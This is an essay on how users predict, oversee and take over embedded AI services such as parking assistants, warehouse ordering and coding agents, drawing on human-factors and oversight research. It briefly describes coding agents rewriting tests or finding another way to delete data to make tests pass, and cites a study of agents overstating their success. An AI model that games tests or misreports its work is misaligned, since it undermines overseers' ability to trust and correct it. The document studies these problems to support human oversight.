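# User control, understanding and takeover when AI services run inside larger systems

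## Embedded AI services and what is left to the user

An embedded AI service is a machine-learning component that decides or acts as part of a larger system, and whose workings are only partly visible to the user. Examples are the parking assistant in a car, the component of a warehouse system that orders new stock, and the software agent that edits and runs code inside a programmer's tools. "User" here means the person working with the running system, such as the driver, the stock manager or the programmer. Developers can also control the component by retraining it or rewriting the product around it, but neither helps a driver whose car is about to hit something.

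The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a person formerly did. Machine learning adds uncertainty because even a component's programmer may find its choices hard to explain or predict, as Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues point out in *Meaningful human control* (2021). Embedding the component in a larger system adds more uncertainty, because a choice may pass through several other parts of the system before the user sees any sign of it.

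### Three chains from input to effect

In each of the three examples, the service makes a choice based on an input, something carries out that choice, and this has an effect. The commit point is the moment somewhere in this chain after which nobody can reasonably stop or undo the action.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes how automatic parking reduces the driver's role. A driver who parks by hand judges the situation and corrects the steering or speed every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With automatic parking, she picks the space and starts the manoeuvre, and the car steers and moves back and forth; she need not sit in it. The software takes input from cameras and distance sensors, chooses the next movement, and executes it through the steering, motor and brakes. She sees the car move but usually can't see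 which objects the software has recognised. If a group of preschoolers approaches, she can halt the car and let it resume once they have passed, and if it is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she can park it herself. The commit point for each small movement comes just before contact, so she has seconds at most to intervene.

In the warehouse, where events move more slowly, the component uses stock counts and past sales to determine whether an item needs reordering and in what quantity. Herrmann says the order can then proceed in three ways: another AI system selects the supplier and schedules the transport, conventional software places the order, or clerks place it. In each case, he holds that a person must first be able to review the order and change its timing or quantity, for instance to delay a delivery until a storm has passed. The stock manager sees the order as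 a line in a list, without the forecast that produced it. She may have hours or days before the supplier ships the goods, but she may also have several hundred other lines to read. A clerk who places the orders adds no protection if his job is to execute whatever the list contains.

A coding agent is a language model connected to a programmer's files and command line. The programmer types a request, the agent reads some files and chooses an edit or a command, the tool runs it, and the output becomes part of the next input. One request can set off dozens of these rounds, each with its own pending action (one the system has chosen but not yet carried out) and its own commit point. The programmer can quickly restore an edited file from an earlier version, but may be unable to restore a deleted database that had no backup. She sees a running description of the steps and the resulting changes.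 Depending on the settings, she also sees permission prompts that each ask her to approve one action before it runs.

Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, discuss a broader kind of agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for its user across many areas of life. They compare it with a human assistant who keeps buying the wrong tickets and arranging the wrong visas. The employer must check everything before mistakes have consequences, and ends up with more work than before. Similarly, a programmer gains little from an agent if she must redo its reasoning at every step.

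### What the user can still do

Companies mostly design AI to reduce the need for interaction, and Herrmann argues that users should not have to monitor it in detail or correct it repeatedly. If they do, the system should be replaced or reconfigured. Users still interact with the AI occasionally, before, during or after it acts.

The user can set limits before the system acts. The driver picks the space, the stock manager caps the quantity for an item, and the programmer lists the folders in which the agent may write. In the debate on autonomous weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini call this "boxed autonomy", as Calvert (2025) reports in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Limits are useful because they work even when nobody is paying attention. But they cover only what the user thought of in advance, so a driver who has never considered tree roots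 will not set a limit for them.

The user can also approve each action before it runs, or watch the system act and keep a veto. In the seminar report *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg describes approval as putting a human "in the loop" and monitoring with the possibility of intervening as putting a human "on the loop". An intervention temporarily stops, changes or replaces an automated action without redesigning the system, and can be anything from a short pause to a changed threshold. When the user does the task directly, as the driver does near the tree, the intervention is a takeover.

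A user who doesn't notice a problem before an action takes effect can only repair the result, for example by returning surplus goods, restoring a file or paying for a dent. How much the repair helps depends entirely on where the commit point was.

One person often holds several of these roles. A programmer may limit the agent to one folder, approve its commands, skim its edits as they appear, and still have to restore a file later.

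### Levels of automation

The usual way to describe how much a system leaves to its user is a ten-level scale that originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their manipulators. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made standard in 2000 with their paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and adds what each level leaves to the user.

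| Level | What the computer does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Executes its suggestion if the user approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a restricted time for a veto, then executes | Vetoes in time, or lets it run |
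| 7 | Executes, then always informs the user | Repairs |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the user only on request | Asks, then repairs |
| 9 | Executes, and informs the user only if it decides to | Repairs what comes to light |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the user | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than its size on the scale suggests, because it changes what happens when the user does nothing. An order that the stock manager overlooks stays in the warehouse system at level 5 but goes to the supplier at level 6. The scale also does not specify how long the restricted time is, so a two-second countdown on a dashboard and an order held until Friday both count as level 6, although only the held order leaves enough time for a telephone call.

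Parasuraman and colleagues found a single number too coarse for another reason. They split a task into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. If the warehouse component gathers the stock counts, forecasts demand and suggests an order by itself, then sends the order once the manager approves, it is only at level 5 on the ten-level scale. Looking at each function separately shows that the manager has kept only part of the selection, and that everything she might use to judge the suggestion comes from the system that made it.

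Their model also covers how a given degree of automation affects the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill. Interest in these effects explains the appeal of intermediate levels of automation. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experimental study of a dynamic control task, designers had long assigned each task either to the human or to the machine, and researchers then turned to intermediate levels to keep the operator involved.

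### Why watching is difficult

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses process plants and flight decks. Its central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting the operator. *Supervisory Control Systems* (National Research Council, 1983) describes a growing number of jobs in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do.

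The user is typically left with two tasks, monitoring and taking over, and Bainbridge argues that automation undermines both. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual skill also fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may set the process oscillating and then struggle to tell whether the plant or his own control is at fault. How much skill people lose has to be measured. Operators are also likely to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than average. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the problem with using unskilled monitors, who would not know what they were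 looking for.

Even a skilled person needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. This takes time to build. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from an automatic system within seconds doesn't have that time and acts on minimal information.

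To project what comes next, the user also needs a mental model, meaning beliefs about how the system behaves. In Herrmann's example of the driver by the tree, the car may be heading for the soil because a camera is dirty or because the software never takes such ground into account, and from outside the two cases look the same. If the camera is dirty, the driver can clean it and rely on the car next time, but if the software is the cause, she will have to intervene at every tree.

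A user who understands how a system works in general can still predict its behavior wrongly if they are mistaken about its mode, the state that determines how it responds to a given input. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off the brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in ahead trigger unwanted braking, and sometimes forget to switch it back on. They know what the assistant does, but they expect it to brake when it is off. A programmer can make the same mistake about whether her agent is set to ask before it runs a command.

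People perform worse when they have to take over a task that automation has been doing for them, because they have lost track of the situation and perhaps some of the skill. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A related weakness, automation bias, affects people who are looking directly at the system's output. It is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition in which the output serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The paper adds that the bias is especially likely when a system works well, since it is then rational to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, the habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

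Bainbridge's paper is a short argument about trained operators, and not all of it applies to someone parking a car. A driver who steers by hand for the rest of the day keeps most of her skill, even if her understanding of the particular manoeuvre fades. Bainbridge's point about checking, however, applies directly to the coding agent. She argued that if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no human can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly; the monitor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

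### What makes control meaningful

Philosophers have approached the question of how much control is enough through the idea of meaningful human control, which began in the debate on autonomous weapons and then spread to cars, surgery and hiring. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues restate for AI in general. The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system understand, in moral as well as technical terms, what it does, what it can do and what may result. That understanding must be good enough for the system's actions to be traced back to it.

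Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer. The mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Similarly, a system under meaningful control should change its behaviour when the relevant reasons change. A parking assistant that brakes for children but not for a tree tracks some of the driver's reasons and misses one. Tracing would fail if nobody involved understood why the assistant brakes for one and not the other.

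"At least one person" is a weak demand from the user's point of view. An engineer at the manufacturer could satisfy the tracing condition alone, while the driver neither understands the system nor can do anything about it. The theory is about who can fairly bear responsibility, and that person may be far from the car or may already have lost control of it. Kuilman and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver, who has little control over the car but chose to get into it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give more weight to the user's position by adding that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They also ask designers to specify the domain in which the system should operate. Kuilman and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for a general-purpose assistant, since it is unclear who would decide how large the domain is and which duties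 apply in it. It seems easier to do for a coding agent confined to one project, and easier still for a parking assistant.

Sterz and colleagues start from the individual instead, from a person who oversees a system in order to reduce risk. They argue that such a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action averts it, if they know of the risk and of the action, if they can actually bring themselves to carry it out, and if they want to. This gives four conditions, which they hold to be jointly necessary and sufficient for effective oversight:

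- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button offers only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can remove this, and so can a job so dull that any normal mind wanders. A reflexive slap on the stop button still counts.
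- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests.

The conditions come from conceptual analysis and the literature on moral responsibility, not from an experiment. Sterz and colleagues would call a person morally responsible if the first three are met. They do not specify how much of each condition is enough because, they argue, a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different amounts. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues later adopted all four conditions, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and the psychology of work, describes its advice as consistent with them.

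Applying the conditions for human oversight to ordinary users takes some care. European law requires human oversight for high-risk AI but does not demand it of private end users, and a driver parking her own car has not taken on a supervisor's job. A user's intentions may also be mixed. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who must both pick the best candidates and watch the software for unfairness. A programmer using a coding agent is in a similar position, because she wants the feature finished today and is also the only person checking the agent. Still, she can control the agent only if she knows what it is about to do and can change it.

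Time pressure reduces both of these. Sterz and colleagues note that a few seconds' warning may be too short for a person to understand the situation, and that the person may not manage to press the override button if the option lasts only a split second. A user may therefore be unable to make an intervention that the system formally allows. The user's control over an embedded service depends on whether the user can predict what the system will do next, whether the user can act to stop, change or replace it, and whether there is enough time. There is enough time if the interval from the first sign the user could notice to the commit point is longer than the user and the system together need to notice, understand, decide, act and make the act take effect.

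## What a user must know to predict the next step

When a driver presses a button in her car, she uses her mental model of the car to predict what it will do. Her prediction can be wrong because she misunderstands the car or because the display leaves out something that affects the next step. In the second case, being more careful won't help her, but engineers can find the fault before anyone drives the car.

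### Comparing the machine with the user's model

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann use one state machine to describe the machine and another to describe the user's mental model of it. A state machine lists the states something can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. Some events come from the user, such as a button press, and others happen by themselves, such as a timer running out. Degani and Heymann base the user's model on the manual, the training and what the display shows.

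The user's model is normally much smaller. A driver doesn't need to know every internal state of a gearbox, so the analyst decides which differences matter for the task and groups the machine's states accordingly. The user's model is good enough if she can always tell which group the machine is in and which group it will enter next.

To test this, the analyst starts both state machines in matching states, applies each possible event to both, and records the resulting pairs of states. The analyst repeats this from each new pair until no new ones turn up, and can ignore pairs that no sequence of events can reach. A program can do this search and return the sequence of events that leads to a fault.

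Degani and Heymann look for three kinds of fault among the reachable pairs. In an error state, the user believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that is missing from the user's model. For example, a second press of a car's "resume" button might raise the target speed. A driver who doesn't know this can't use the function, and will be surprised when she triggers it by accident. In an augmenting state, the user expects a change that the machine will not make. For example, a driver might expect the button to work at walking pace when it works only above 30 km/h.

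### A cruise assistant with a hidden state

A hypothetical cruise assistant holds a car at a chosen speed and has a camera and a learned component that reads speed-limit signs. The driver presses Set to store and hold her current speed, touches the brake to suspend the assistant, and presses Resume to restart it. If the camera reads a new sign while the assistant is suspended, the speed on the sign replaces the stored speed. The display shows only the word CRUISE or STANDBY.

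The machine has four states. The last four columns give the state that follows each event.

| State | Who controls the speed, and what the assistant has stored | Display | Brake | Resume | Set | New sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant holds the driver's speed | CRUISE | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Assistant holds the sign's speed | CRUISE | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Driver controls; her own speed is in memory | STANDBY | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
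| 4 | Driver controls; the sign's speed is in memory | STANDBY | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

According to the manual, Resume returns the car to the speed the driver set before. Her mental model therefore leaves out road signs and has two states: A, in which the car holds her speed, and B, in which the assistant is on standby. In this model, braking moves the car from A to B, and pressing Resume or Set returns it to A.

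The search begins with the pair 1A, where the driver's model matches the machine. The brake leads to 3B, and Resume leads back to 1A. She may do this for months without a surprise. But if the camera reads a sign during 3B, the pair becomes 4B. This is not yet an error, since she controls the speed herself in both states. If she then presses Resume, the machine enters state 2 while her model enters state A, and 2A is an error state. From there the brake leads to 4B and Set leads to 1A. Both pairs have already been found, so the search ends. Of the eight possible pairs, four can occur and one is faulty. The shortest path to the faulty pair is that she brakes, the camera reads a sign, and she presses Resume.

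A driver might set cruise control to 60 km/h because of heavy rain, brake behind a tractor, and pass a 100 km/h sign. When the tractor turns off the road, she presses Resume, expecting the car to return to 60, but it accelerates towards 100. The same thing happens if the camera misreads an advertisement as a 100 km/h sign.

A better manual would not fix the fault. Even a driver who knows exactly how signs affect the stored speed can't tell from the word STANDBY which of two things Resume will do. She can see the road signs, but not whether the camera has read them. All she can do is avoid Resume and press Set once she has reached the speed she wants.

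A designer can fix this by adding a small road-sign symbol that lights up whenever the active or stored speed comes from a sign. The two words, with and without the symbol, now distinguish all four states, so the driver can use a four-state model that matches the machine. Repeating the search from state 1 produces only matching pairs. The symbol doesn't show her which speed the car is about to select, and the designer might well prefer to display the number.

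### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Degani and Heymann's test assumes a user who sees every indicator and remembers what it means. Real users are prone to mode confusion, a false belief about which mode the system is in, even when the information is in front of them. Nadine Sarter and David Woods described an example from a highly automated airliner in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995). Pilots entered a descent target in one window on the control panel, and the autopilot treated the number as a vertical speed or a flight path angle, depending on the mode. The settings for 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike, and pilots had to check a separate label to tell them apart.

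In January 1992 an Airbus A320 with this arrangement hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had been descending at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times the rate the approach called for. French investigators could not determine the cause with certainty, but they took seriously the possibility that the crew had meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the digits 33 stood for 3,300 feet per minute. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speeds with four digits.

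A formal search for missing information would probably have found no problem with the original panel, because the label did distinguish the two modes. The search only finds displays where a correct prediction is impossible, so tests with people are needed to find those where it is possible but unlikely.

### Six things to know about the next step

In a state machine, the next action depends on the current state, the incoming event and the rule that connects them. To predict what an embedded service will do next, a user therefore needs to know its current mode (including who is in control), what it senses, the rule that applies now and the pending action. A user who may have to intervene also needs to know the commit point, which determines how long her prediction remains useful, and the conditions under which the service will hand the task to her.

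| What the user needs to know | Parking assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode and who is in control | Manoeuvring, paused, or waiting for the driver | Planning only, asking before commands, or running freely |
| What the service senses | Solid objects near the car, perhaps not soft ground | Files it has opened and the output of its commands |
| The rule that matters now | Stop when an object comes too close | Keep editing until the tests pass |
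| Pending action | Reverse half a metre to the left | Delete a folder of test data |
| Commit point | Just before contact | The start of the command, if there is no backup |
| When it hands back | A blocked sensor, or too little room | A missing password, or repeated failure |

This list comes from reasoning about state machines and interventions, and an experiment might show that some items matter little in practice. Knowing one item can also partly make up for not knowing another. If the programmer can see that the agent is about to delete the test data, she can stop it without knowing what led to that step. But if she doesn't know that it will keep trying to make the tests pass, she won't expect it to find another way to remove the data a minute later.

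When an intervention ends, control returns to the automated system, and Herrmann holds that users must clearly notice this. Otherwise, a driver who paused the parking assistant because of some children may still think it is paused when the car begins to move.

None of this requires the user to understand the whole system. The parking assistant may contain millions of numerical parameters, but the driver needs to know only how it behaves in ways that affect the current manoeuvre.

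### When the rule is learned

The cruise assistant was easy to analyse because its rule fits in a table. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations, and a camera image contains far more than twenty values. Software can search very large sets of states, so size alone doesn't rule out the formal test. But nobody can write down a learned rule in terms that a driver could remember. She has to rely on a summary, such as "it stops for anything solid", which will be wrong in some cases.

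Some summaries of a system let users predict it well. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) proposes that people can predict even a complex algorithm if the concept behind it is available (they already have it), compact (it forms a single idea) and aligned (they apply it the way the algorithm does). Its 1,250 participants predicted the behaviour of algorithms that rank social-media posts. Among participants whose algorithm met all three criteria, 61% formed a mental model that matched it closely or completely, compared with fewer than 1% of the other participants.

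Participants whose model completely matched the algorithm predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, so applying the right model was rarely the difficulty. Most people failed to find it. Yet 8% of participants reached an accuracy of 80% or more with a model that matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. That may be good enough for ranking posts, but it is more worrying for a driver, because a wrong model can predict correctly in ordinary conditions and fail when something unusual appears in front of the car.

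Language models add another difficulty, because the same request can produce different outputs. In the cruise assistant, each combination of state and event led to exactly one next state. A coding agent asked twice to fix the same bug may edit a file the first time and rewrite a test the second. Even with a perfect mental model, a programmer could then predict only a range of possible next steps and perhaps their likelihoods. She may do better predicting what the agent can't do. If its permissions confine it to one folder, she knows that files elsewhere are safe from it, whichever command it chooses.

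The service's next step also depends on other components. In a coding agent, software called a framework connects the language model to its tools. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a large comparison of such agents, shows two of them taking different paths through the same software problem although both run in the same framework. It also finds that differences between frameworks shrink as the language models improve, so programmers' experience with one framework should carry over better to another. But a failed test, a changed file or a website that blocks automated visitors can still send an agent in a direction that its user had no reason to expect.

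Users can find out more about a learned rule by experimenting with it. Herrmann describes a plant operator whose predictive maintenance system warns that a pump is about to fail. She keeps a spare ready and ignores the warning to see whether the pump fails. She could also raise the threshold for pressure fluctuations and check whether the system would still have caught earlier failures. Such experiments are possible only when a wrong guess does little harm and the result is known soon, so a driver can't use them to learn whether her car brakes for children.

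### Learning where the system fails

The stock manager in the warehouse can often see the whole pending order, including the item and quantity, but she still has to tell whether it's a mistake. To do this, she needs to know the system's error boundary. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns true if the output is correct and false if it isn't. Her mental model is her own guess at this function, based on the features she can see.

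Bansal and colleagues tested how well people learn such boundaries with a game in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI adviser named Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Workers could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or earn nothing by pressing a button that computed the correct answer. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

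One worker's choices show how this learning goes. Marvin was wrong about all small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began overriding Marvin on small red ones. The worker then lost money on small blue circles and eventually learned to override Marvin on those too. The worker began to distrust Marvin on all small circles, whatever their colour, only after another mistake on a red one. A user who has worked out only part of a pattern can therefore be confident but wrong about other cases that belong to it.

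Simple error patterns were easier to learn. Workers earned more when one combination of features, such as red and square, described all of Marvin's errors than when it took two. They generally earned less as the number of visible features grew. Designers face a conflict because giving a system more features can make it more accurate but its mistakes harder to foresee.

Randomness also made the boundary harder to learn, most of all when it affected both sides. In two versions of the game, Marvin was wrong about 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern and right about all others. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time, but the randomness made it difficult for them to trust Marvin. He was right in more rounds in the 70% version, yet fewer than half of the workers trusted him in those rounds. In another version, he was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted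 the pattern and 15% of the rest, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout.

The payoffs may explain part of the difficulty in that last version. Accepting Marvin's answer was profitable on average as long as the chance of an error was below 20%, so workers should still have accepted its answers outside the pattern. But the average profit from doing so fell from 4 cents to 1, and about one acceptance in seven cost 16 cents, so workers who followed the best policy would often have felt punished for it.

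The experiment makes learning easier than it usually is. Workers found out after every round whether their decision had been right, whereas a stock manager may wait weeks to learn whether an order was too large, and may never find out if she cancels it. Each condition also had only 25 workers, and the researchers removed the bottom quarter by performance to exclude careless answers. This may also have removed some people who tried and failed. Still, the results support the researchers' main recommendation that, of two equally accurate systems, a developer should prefer the one whose errors follow a simple and reliable pattern, because its users will know better when to intervene.

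### When an update changes the pattern

A user who has learned an AI's error boundary can lose the benefit when the AI is updated. A companion paper by the same group, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), used the same kind of game over 150 rounds and halfway through replaced the adviser, which was 80% accurate, with one that was 85% accurate. The combined performance of human and AI improved when the new adviser's errors stayed within the pattern workers had learned, but fell when it made errors in new places, despite its higher accuracy. Workers then learned the new pattern and their results settled again.

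The group measures this property with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = (cases that both models get right) ÷ (cases that the old model got right)

Suppose the old model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and two candidate updates are each right in 850. Update P keeps all 800 right and corrects 50 of the old errors, so its score is 800/800, or 100%. Update Q corrects 170 of the old errors but gets 120 of the 800 wrong, so its score is 680/800, or 85%. That is no better than we would expect if its errors were unrelated to the old model's.

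A user who has learned the old boundary perfectly accepts the system's answer in the 800 cases where the old model was right and handles the other 200 herself. With the payoffs from Marvin's assembly line, she earned $32 this way before the update. If she keeps doing this after update P, she still earns $32, and she can gain another $2 by learning where the new model has improved. If she keeps doing it after update Q, she earns $27.20 from 680 correct answers and loses $19.20 on 120 wrong ones, which leaves $8. Even if a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, she would earn $22.40 with update Q, which is still less than before.

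Developers can train a new model for compatibility by penalizing errors on cases that the old model handled correctly, and they can choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility. The companion paper simulated updates in three high-stakes domains and found that compatibility can be surprisingly low when developers simply train on more data. In medicine or criminal justice, where a wrong answer affects a third person, a user's comfort with the old model's errors is a weak reason to keep them.

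Users also differ in which cases they see. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) weights the penalty towards each user's own history. The "users" in one of its tests were household categories such as wife and child. One weighting improved the compromise by 72% for one category and worsened it by 21% for another. Choosing the best weighting for each improved it by an average of 12.7%, with a large spread. The benefit of personal updates is uncertain, and a company that made them would have to maintain many versions of its system.

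The compatibility score measures whether an agent's answers are right, so it can miss an update that changes how the agent reaches them. For example, a coding agent that used to run the tests before deleting old files might start deleting the files first. If it still produces working code each time, its compatibility score is 100%, but a programmer who relied on the tests as her cue to start paying attention no longer gets that cue before the deletion. To predict the next step, she also needs the order of actions to stay the same.

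### How well people predict language-model agents

Much of the research in this area examines what people expect language models to get right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collects 19,000 examples of how people change their beliefs about whether a model will answer one question correctly after seeing it answer another, using questions from 79 tasks in standard tests. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' successes didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. Strong answers can lead a user to trust a model with questions it will get wrong.

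*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked participants what would motivate a language model and compared their answers with the models' reports. The correlation was 0.39, so participants' expectations accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the reports. The reports matched what participants expected would motivate other people slightly better, with a correlation of 0.47. This suggests that users know models only moderately well, though a model's report about its motivation may be only weakly related to what it does next.

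Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people who used generative AI, most of them often, but had never used an agent. Each spent an hour on two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides, with the commercial agents Operator and Manus. Both agents can operate a web browser and let the user take control of it. The interviewer regularly asked participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next.

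Many participants didn't know what the agent would do in response to a request. Some gave the agent only the first step of a task, intending to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long, careful instructions because they believed everything depended on the first message. Some found by trial and error that the agent could do more than they had thought, but they learned this only for the task at hand.

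The most serious misunderstandings concerned who was in control. Operator asked participants to "Take Over" so they could sign in to a slide-making website and then return control. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. "You're throwing the job back at me", one complained. In Degani and Heymann's terms this is an error state, because the user believed the agent had given up the task when it was waiting for a password.

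Operator also tended to freeze without an error message when a website blocked it. Fourteen of the 31 participants had at least one operational error like this, and many either didn't notice or blamed their own computer. They thought the agent was working when it was stuck, so they saw no reason to step in.

Shome and colleagues chose simple tasks, and participants completed most of them reasonably well and were generally impressed. The study covers beginners in their first hour with products that have since changed; OpenAI, for example, has merged Operator into another agent. Some of the confusion would probably fade with practice, though a silent freeze would remain hard to recognise. The researchers used participants' answers about what would happen next to identify common problems but didn't score them, so the study doesn't show how often participants predicted correctly.

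Users may not be able to rely on an agent to forecast its own work for them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested how well agents could estimate their chance of having succeeded after finishing a task. One Gemini model's average estimate was 77%, while its actual success rate was 22%. Instructing agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the most accurate estimates but did not remove the overconfidence. An agent that misjudges finished work may also misjudge work it has yet to do, although announcing a single next command is easier than judging a whole solution.

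Programmers who use agents every day might predict them much better than beginners do, but no one seems to have published an experiment that tests this by pausing a coding agent, asking its user to name the next command, and comparing the answer with what the agent does. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, notes that earlier studies of failure covered the agents' internal steps or what became of the finished code, but not how developers correct an agent while it works. These corrections are useful evidence because they often follow something the user did not expect the agent to do. A session without corrections is harder to interpret, because the programmer may have predicted every step or may not have been watching.

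## Showing the next action before it happens

A user who can't predict what an embedded service will do may still be able to control it if she can see its next action before it happens. A machine can move in a way that signals where it is heading, a display can show how likely the service is to fail, or an agent can write out a plan for her to check.

### Movement that reveals the goal

When two people clear a table together, each watches the other's hands to work out which dish the other will take next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of motion that help with this. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

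Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give formulas for both. They assume that observers expect efficient movement, and they measure inefficiency with a cost C, such as the length of the path. For a known goal G, the observer expects the cheapest path from the start S to G. Other paths become exponentially less predictable as their cost rises:

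predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

Legibility starts from the part of the path that the observer has seen so far, from S to the current position Q. V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. The probability that the observer assigns to each goal is then proportional to:

P(G) × exp(−[C(path from S to Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The square bracket is the detour the machine has made if G really is its goal, so the observer favours the goal that makes the movement look least wasteful. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement, which lasts a time T:

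legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t

The weight f(t) is largest at the beginning, because an observer gains more from learning the goal early.

The two properties conflict when possible goals are close together. Suppose a robot hand starts midway between two cups that stand 10 cm apart and 40 cm in front of it. It will take the right-hand cup, the cost is the path length in centimetres, and both cups are equally likely at first. If the hand reaches straight for the cup, the formula gives that cup a probability of only 60% after the hand has moved 10 cm forward. If the hand swings 5 cm to the right over the same distance and then goes straight ahead, the probability is 84%. The swing makes the goal easier to infer and adds only 0.9 cm to the path, but under the model, someone who knows the goal would consider this path only 42% as likely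 as the direct one.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested this on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and correctness, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. Other participants, who knew the goal, imagined the movement and then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, each explaining about 2% of the variation.

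HERB was an exception, because its direct reach matched expectations no better than its curved one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formulas work only if the designer knows what the observer considers efficient, and people may not agree on what is efficient for an unfamiliar machine.

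Too much exaggeration also confuses people. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limited how inefficient the path could be. In tests reported in their 2014 paper, legibility rose as they relaxed this limit, then levelled off. In a follow-up study, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe the robot was heading for neither object.

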